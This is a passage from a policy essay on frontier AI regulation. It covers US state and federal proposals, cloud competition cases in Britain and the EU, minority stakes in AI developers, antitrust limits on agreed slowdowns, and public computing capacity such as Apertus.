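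Under the American state laws, the firm gets only the information that the developer publishes for everyone. Each model report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. These reports are much more useful for checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon than for checking whether it will sort a patient's message correctly.

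### The competing proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed their own plans the same month. The plans differ most on whether anyone may stop a model.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, conduct a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would therefore need no licence, although CAISI would certify the private firms that assess them. Federal agencies would not use models that had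 not gone through an evaluation, which gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, argues that the order of these steps matters. Congress can override state laws in a day, whereas CAISI may need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. If Congress acted first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. OpenAI says the override should come once the federal framework is in place, but a legislature would have to define when that is. The safest course would be to let state laws lapse only after CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations on time. Illinois already has a rule of this kind that lets a developer comply through a federal law instead only if that law also requires independent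 audits.

OpenAI's blueprint goes further than the state laws by calling for regular outside assessments of highly capable models inside companies and of progress towards AI that improves itself. But its duty to report critical incidents is weaker, because it covers only "deployed models". The state laws also cover incidents with internal models, and their reporting forms include questions about internal use. If Congress adopted OpenAI's wording and overrode the state laws, a developer might no longer have to report an accident with an unreleased model.

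Anthropic's June plan would go further. As Khan describes it, the plan would create a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests.

A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, and Politico published on 16 October, is more cautious. The government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

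A court hearing would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, where no judge examined the evidence before the shutdown. But "imminent" danger is hard to prove before a release, when nobody has yet used the model to cause harm. The test works especially badly for open-weight models, because by the time the danger is imminent, a recall is impossible. A better rule might let officials order a short delay on weaker evidence but require them to convince a judge to extend it.

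The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would control production most directly. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would apply to work inside companies, which release rules do not affect, but inspectors would need a way to tell forbidden research from ordinary AI help with programming.

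California's SB 53 already yields to federal law, so a federal override would matter less to the state than the dispute in Washington suggests. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The defence department could therefore exempt a developer from part of it through the terms of a purchase.

### What if developers cannot predict what others will do with a model?

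All these laws and proposals rely heavily on developers' knowledge of their own models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this knowledge is becoming less complete because people can make a model more capable without retraining it. They can give it more computing time for each answer, build software around it, or combine it with restricted data.

Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools for reading and debugging code, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Other groups have since built similar systems on models they did not train. Published methods like this spread much more easily than closed models. A developer can't test every combination of model and tools before release, or test with classified data it doesn't have.

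The state laws deal poorly with models that become more capable after release without any change by the developer. They require a new report when a developer releases a model or substantially modifies one. If a customer finds a way to make an old model far better at hacking, the developer does not have to produce a new report, because it has not modified the model, unless its own framework requires one.

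But the objection doesn't show that rules on models are useless. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that the underlying model still limits what outsiders can achieve, and they want to add to the existing controls. Developers could test what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do, and repeat the test when new methods appear. They could also watch public forums and rankings of AI agents for such methods. A developer that keeps its model behind an API can still respond to what it finds, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5. Legislators could require a new assessment whenever credible evidence from any source shows that a released model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

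This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can close the gap after release. The case for thorough testing before release is therefore strongest for the models whose later uses are hardest to predict.

### Do heavy rules protect the largest companies?

The worry about entrenchment is that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost every large developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Goemans and colleagues likewise warn that licences may favour incumbents.

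The present state laws probably do little to keep competitors out, and the need for compute is a much larger barrier. California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and a start-up below it owes only basic reports. The threshold counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary. A hospital or software firm does not become a frontier developer by buying an AI product. Even for a company just over the threshold, $10 million is small compared with the cost of building a leading model.

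The politics of SB 53 also fit the entrenchment theory badly. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, even though their members include companies that would gain from it under that theory. Anthropic supported the bill, which could reflect conviction or self-interest.

Mandatory evaluation before release threatens competition more, mainly because it delays releases. Google can keep selling its older models and advertising while it waits for a result, but a start-up with one product might run out of money. OpenAI's deadline for CAISI would limit this harm, but a company could then release a dangerous model because the evaluators were short of staff. Congress would do better to give CAISI enough staff and keep the evaluation free for companies launching their first frontier model.

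Incumbents may gain more from helping to write the tests. CAISI would develop its methods for measuring self-improving AI with frontier developers, who have the models and most of the expertise. The official test could then be designed around a way of building models that only the established companies use, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage. Khan notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry would. The government would still need the companies' cooperation at first, but it could publish draft methods and let universities, smaller developers and professional bodies challenge them before they became binding.

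## Can competition law, utility rules or public computing capacity change who holds control?

Laws on frontier developers govern how a company builds and releases a model, but leave it free to own a cloud, invest in rivals and decide whom to serve. Competition law and utility regulation address those choices, and governments can also build their own computing capacity. So far these efforts have made it somewhat easier for customers to leave a cloud provider but have not changed which companies make frontier models.

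### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

Competition law mostly works after the event, when an authority or a rival sues over one company's conduct, and the case can take years. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that this is too slow for AI and that American courts have narrowed the doctrines a plaintiff would need. One is the essential-facilities doctrine, which requires a monopolist to share something competitors cannot feasibly copy, if it has denied them access and could provide it. A large cloud might fit that description, but the Supreme Court has been sceptical of the doctrine and has never adopted it. Developers also have a reason not to sue a cloud company, because they may soon need its chips.

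Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore set rules in advance, as legislatures did for railways and telephones. One such rule, structural separation, bars a company from operating in two related lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a cloud company from selling its own models, so Google would have to give up either Gemini or its cloud business.

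A regulator can enforce separation fairly easily, because it only has to check what businesses a company is in. But separation is drastic, and it would lose some savings, such as those Google gets from designing chips and models together. The railway rule also had a gap, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that railways could carry coal from separate companies whose shares they owned. A separation rule with the same gap would let Amazon keep hosting Claude and profiting from it as a shareholder in Anthropic.

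Equal treatment is a milder rule that lets a company run both businesses but requires it to serve outsiders on the same terms as its own divisions, often at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this the second-best way to stop a company from favouring itself. To enforce the rule, somebody has to inspect prices and service, and customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

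Interoperability rules require suppliers to make their products work together. American regulators required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider, which removed a common reason to stay. A shared API format could likewise let the maker of the triage tool switch to another developer's model without rewriting its software. It would still have to retest the tool with the new model.

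The last proposal is a public option, a service that government provides alongside private ones. It could hold down prices and serve people whom private companies neglect.

Sitaraman's later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose models matched or beat American ones with a fraction of the resources. If such developers became common, there would be less reason to regulate models like utilities. The case for regulating clouds would remain, because even developers that need few chips still have to rent them.

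### A cloud that sells its own model and a rival's

A hypothetical example helps explain equal treatment. A cloud company sells its own model for $8 per million tokens. It also hosts a rival developer's model and charges the rival $5 per million tokens for computing. The rival's other costs, such as research and staff, come to $4 per million tokens, so it must charge at least $9 to break even. The rival loses customers to the cloud company's model even if its own is equally good and costs the same to run.

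The computing costs the cloud company only $3. If its other costs are also $4, it earns $1 on every million tokens. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. An equally efficient rival can survive only if

w + c ≤ p,

where w is the price it pays for computing, c is its other costs and p is the price of the cloud company's own model. Here 5 + 4 is more than 8.

Making the cloud company charge its own model division $5 as well would not be enough. The model division would report a $1 loss, but the cloud division would report a $2 profit, so the company as a whole would still earn $1. A regulator would have to make the company either raise the price of its model to $9, which hurts customers, or cut the price of computing to $4. Under separation, an independent model company that paid $5 for computing could not sell at $8 for long.

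American law offers the rival little help. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against AT&T by competing internet providers because AT&T had no duty to sell to them. European courts, however, treat a margin squeeze by a dominant company as unlawful in itself.

Because chips are scarce, equal treatment has to cover access to them as well as price. Suppose the cloud company has 1,000 chips to spare, and its own model and a rival's each need 600. If it serves its own model first, the rival gets 400. A proportional split would give each 500. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* says that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found large clouds giving companies they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups. But a strictly proportional rule would be unfair to a developer that had reserved chips years ahead. It would be fairer to honour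 reservations, publish the method for sharing out the rest and make the cloud company's own model division wait in the same queue.

The Vanderbilt group also describes a start-up that has built its product on Amazon's cloud. The start-up wants to offer Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, but of the three only Claude is built into Amazon's service, and it would have to pay a fee to move its data elsewhere. The example is now partly out of date, because a new contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to offer its models on other clouds before any regulator required it.

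Equal access is harder to justify for the most dangerous models. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that equal-access rules could cover models and APIs as well as clouds, but a strict duty to serve everyone would have stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. It could also prevent a cloud provider from refusing a customer that failed an identity check. A legislature could allow companies to refuse customers on safety grounds if they published their criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

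### Where the cloud cases stand

No authority has yet imposed separation or full equal treatment on a cloud provider that sells AI models. Regulators in Europe have concentrated on making it easier for customers to leave a provider.

| Measure | Companies | Result so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cloud inquiry | Amazon, Microsoft | Voluntary changes, March 2026 | Progress report, spring 2027 |
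| UK business software case | Microsoft | Proposed special status, October 2026 | Decision by 13 February 2027 |
| EU Digital Markets Act cases | Amazon, Microsoft | Preliminary findings, June 2026 | Decision expected within weeks |
| EU Data Act | Cloud providers generally | Switching rights since September 2025 | Ban on switching fees, 12 January 2027 |

After an inquiry of almost two years, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power and had for years earned well above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charged some customers of its own cloud. As an illustration,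 the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator write binding rules for them. On 25 March 2026 the board chose a voluntary approach. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies agreed to drop fees for customers who leave, give them at least 180 days to move, and lower fees for using two clouds at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

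Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether this was wise. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* raises the question of whether the regulator is using its new powers too little. Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026) praises the pragmatism of a deal reached before any formal investigation began. The voluntary route produced results quickly, but under it the regulator can only request further improvements. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, wants swift action if the companies fall short, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The share of customers who switch would be a good test. If it is still around 1% after a couple of years without exit fees, the fees were not the main obstacle.

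The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licences, so it opened a separate case covering Windows, Office and related products. In October it proposed giving them special status. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that this status would allow the CMA to treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity" and act on the licences without designating the cloud itself. The CMA would also examine whether other AI assistants can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot. A hospital that already runs on Office may find Copilot the easiest AI tool to buy, even if another is better.

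The CMA says a full cloud investigation remains possible, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) leaves its conclusion on business software until February. Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's position in cloud "does not justify" designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*, but the CMA has not gone that far.

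### Gatekeepers and the right to leave

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. The usual test relies heavily on user numbers, which suits a social network better than a cloud. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds fall below the thresholds, but the law lets the European Commission designate a company for other reasons. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites the two providers' entrenched customers, high switching costs and investment. It also calls their AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud.

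Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited part in that choice, though it expected AI to become more important. The market may have changed since, or the two authorities may have weighed the evidence differently. If the Commission is right, cloud competition increasingly depends on which provider has the best AI partners, and lower exit fees will do little to change that.

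CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two people familiar with the case who expect a final decision, probably in December 2026, and say Amazon and Microsoft will face new obligations as well as the existing ones. The companies would have six months to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports Microsoft's objection that the Commission has overlooked Google's growing cloud and its Gemini models. The objection is fair, because Google's share of the cloud market has been rising and it owns more of the AI stack than either company under investigation.

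The existing duties may also fit clouds badly, because legislators wrote many of them for app stores, search engines and social networks. A ban on favouring one's own products in search rankings doesn't obviously cover a cloud that favours its own model when chips are scarce. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced a third inquiry, into whether the law can effectively address cloud practices. That inquiry could matter more than the two designations, because it may decide what a designated cloud must do.

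The EU's Data Act is simpler and applies to cloud providers of every size. Since 12 September 2025, customers have been able to leave a provider with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within another 30 days. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge only what the move costs it, and after that it may charge nothing. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds side by side for data transfers, but only at cost. Amazon argues that a DMA designation would add little because the Data Act already deals with interoperability, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

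The Data Act's right to leave covers a customer's own data, but not the provider's intellectual property. A hospital could move its patients' messages and the tool's prompts to another cloud, but not a closed model's weights, so it would have to find a new host that offers the same model or test a different one. The Act therefore protects customers of open-weight models best, because any competent host can run the same weights.

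### Why merger law misses minority stakes

Legislators designed merger law mainly for takeovers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought minority stakes in frontier developers and signed long-term supply contracts with them. An authority has to show that merger law applies to such a deal before it can assess whether the deal does harm.

The CMA has reviewed several of these partnerships and decided that none qualified for investigation under merger law, but it did not find that any of them was harmless. It reached this decision on Microsoft's minority investment in Mistral in May 2024. In September 2024 it dropped its review of Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small. That November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that counts as a merger in Britain. In March 2025 it found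 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

American law, as written, is broader. The Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a competitor's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. But companies generally don't have to notify the authorities before buying non-voting shares. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seats.

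A silent stake can still weaken competition, and the concentration index can measure how much. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed in 2000 that if a firm owns a fraction β of a rival's profits without any control, the index rises by

β × a × b,

where a and b are the two firms' market shares. With Google's 14% stake and the 2025 shares of enterprise API use, that gives 0.14 × 21 × 40, or about 118 points. The US Merger Guidelines presume harm from a full merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. The guidelines don't apply that presumption to partial stakes, but the comparison suggests that the stake was not trivial. It also narrows the earlier estimate a good deal, since treating the two companies as one seller added 1,680 points.

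Supply contracts are even harder to challenge. Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology is not a purchase of shares, so an authority would have to treat it as a restrictive agreement and prove how much business it closes to other cloud providers. The Clayton Act's section on exclusive deals covers only goods, so it could apply to Nvidia's chips but not to rented computing.

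In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over details of their partnerships, so that it could study the equity stakes and contracts together. A year later its staff reported that the cloud companies had gained consultation rights, shares of revenue and commitments from the AI developers to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for developers to switch cloud providers and could expose sensitive information to a competitor. The study did not find that anyone had broken the law. Under the previous administration, the FTC also opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

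Authorities hesitate to force the sale of stakes in AI developers partly because a sale could reduce the developer's funding. In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a monopoly case over Google's search engine, asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that this would cut off its funding, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. A forced sale might have given Anthropic more independence from Google but less money to compete with it. It would be less risky to let such investments proceed on condition that the investor's own model team cannot see the developer's confidential information and the developer can buy computing elsewhere.

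### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law can also hinder safety efforts. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

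The subscribers would have to prove an agreement. American courts don't infer one just because competitors say or do similar things. Competitors may also lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. A shared call for a government-led slowdown is therefore fairly safe. A private promise among four companies to stop training larger models would be much riskier, because it would limit what they produce and could let them keep charging high prices for their existing models.

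A good motive would not necessarily make it legal for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is close to the argument for a private slowdown.

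AI companies can do much safety work together without an antitrust waiver. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and warnings about new jailbreaks look similar. Companies risk breaking the law when they exchange prices, release dates or plans for future models, and a serious discussion about the pace of AI development would have to cover the last two.

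Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in November 2026 opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right for shared testing and warnings. An exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown would also let the largest companies decide together how fast everyone's products improve. If a slowdown becomes necessary, a legislature should order it and an outside body should supervise it. The companies would then be following a law instead of agreeing among themselves, and smaller developers and customers could argue about the terms before they took effect.

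### Computers that governments pay for

Public computing capacity is politically easier than separation because it doesn't require a company to give anything up. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026 alone, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October.

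At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion is about $34.5 billion, which the four companies would spend in 17 days. But Europe will spend its money over several years, and the companies' total includes ordinary cloud equipment and Amazon's warehouses. If Europe spent the money evenly over five years, each year's share would be just under 1% of the companies' 2026 budget.

Even so, the gigafactories could train a very capable model. The Commission's original plan called for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. If those chips only matched the H100, one site could train the 400-billion-parameter example model in about two weeks. Europe will have difficulty deciding who gets to use the machines. Private investors are expected to pay much of the cost and will want paying customers, so a public laboratory might get only a small part of a site for a short time. Europe could then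 have little say over frontier models despite owning the computers.

Other countries' programmes are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government. Partners including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed computing or cloud credits. Narechania and Sitaraman warned before the pilot began that such a programme could end up buying services from the same few cloud companies. That would make access cheaper for researchers while giving those companies another large customer.

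Britain owns more of its capacity. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 320 times as much computing power. Training the example model would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for more than eight months. The government plans to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but private capacity is growing much faster.

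### Apertus and the cost of a fallback

Switzerland has used a public supercomputer to make its own model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus. They published its weights, training code and the recipe for its data, which is much more than most open-weight developers disclose. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took

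6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and Apertus has never matched the best closed models. But its makers chose its languages and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, even from data collected before the opt-out. No hospital or medical association has that kind of say over Claude or GPT. Switzerland gained control over one model but still depended on Nvidia's chips.

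A model like this could also serve as a fallback when a foreign provider withdraws its service, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Suppose a health service sorts a million messages a day, and each takes 2,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would need

10⁶ × 2,000 × 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a day.

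An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, so 33 chips would be enough. Allowing five times as many for busy hours makes around 160, or 3% of Isambard-AI. A model that reasons at length before answering might need ten times more. Testing the fallback on real messages beforehand and keeping staff who know how to run it would be harder than providing the chips.

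Singapore's position is more typical of a wealthy country without a frontier developer. In 2018 its government decided to move most of its less sensitive systems to commercial clouds within five years, and the main providers are American. Its national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly by further training open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Land and electricity are scarce, so Singapore paused approvals for new data centres between 2019 and 2022. The latest American export rule also requires licences to send advanced chips there.

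Singapore can still choose between American and Chinese models, which a country tied to one ally might not dare to do. It can keep copies of several open-weight models and enough chips in the country to run essential services. That would protect it from a shutdown like Fable 5's, at least for tasks an older or weaker model can do. These reserves would not give Singapore influence over the next American or Chinese model.

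### What each tool buys

| Tool | Lower prices | Easier exit | A fallback | A voice in making frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from models | Perhaps, through fairer competition | A little | No | No |
| Equal treatment | Mainly for rival developers | A little | No | No |
| Switching and interoperability rules | Some | Yes, between clouds | Only if another host has room | No |
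| Control of minority stakes | May prevent increases | Keeps suppliers more independent | No | No |
| Public computers | For the users they admit | For the users they admit | Yes, with tested open weights | Only if the public body trains a frontier model |
| A publicly made model | Yes, for tasks it can do | Yes | Yes | Over that model, but not its commercial rivals |

The last column is nearly empty because competition law protects customers' choice between products but doesn't give them a say in how companies make those products. A hospital with six good suppliers can refuse bad terms more easily than one with two, and suppliers that want its business may offer longer notice before they retire a model. But if all six train their models in the same way, the hospital can't avoid that training method by switching suppliers.

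Cooperatives would come closer to giving users a say. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government jointly own, and even a model that its users govern. Hospitals could join a cooperative and vote on what it trains. But they would also have to help pay for it, and a frontier model would cost far more than most hospitals could afford, so members would probably have to accept a less capable one.

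For downstream institutions, a tested fallback is probably the best value of these tools. It costs little, does not require winning in court, and strengthens their position in every negotiation with a commercial supplier. Exit rules are second best because Europe already has them. Separation could change the industry far more, but it would take years of litigation and might cut off the investment that keeps some developers independent.

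### Would more frontier developers mean more risk?

Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents would prefer few frontier developers. More companies mean more places where weights could leak or a dangerous experiment could go wrong. If each of n developers has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, for example, the yearly risk is about 3% with three developers and about 7.7% with eight. Competition could also raise q. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that race to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The risk also rises when teams know more about one another's progress.

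These are good reasons not to subsidise new frontier developers carelessly, but they don't apply to most of the tools above. Letting a hospital leave Amazon's cloud or making Google charge Anthropic fairly for chips doesn't create a new frontier developer. The objection applies mainly to cheap public computing for frontier start-ups, and to separation if it left more companies racing each other.

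The calculation also treats q as fixed, whereas a company with no serious competitors might become careless because nobody could replace it. Governments would find it hard to shut down a sole supplier that their hospitals and armed forces relied on. Other developers have the skill and computers to find faults that outsiders miss, and staff who object to unsafe work need other employers to move to. These points don't prove that eight developers are safer than three. To keep the combined yearly risk at 3%, each of the eight would have to bring its own risk below about 0.4%, and competition alone is unlikely to achieve that.

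A government that finances new entrants can attach conditions to its support. It could offer time on public computers only to developers that accept outside testing during training, protect their weights to an agreed standard and give staff a safe way to report problems. A start-up that needs 20,000 chips is more likely to accept such terms than an established company with its own data centres.
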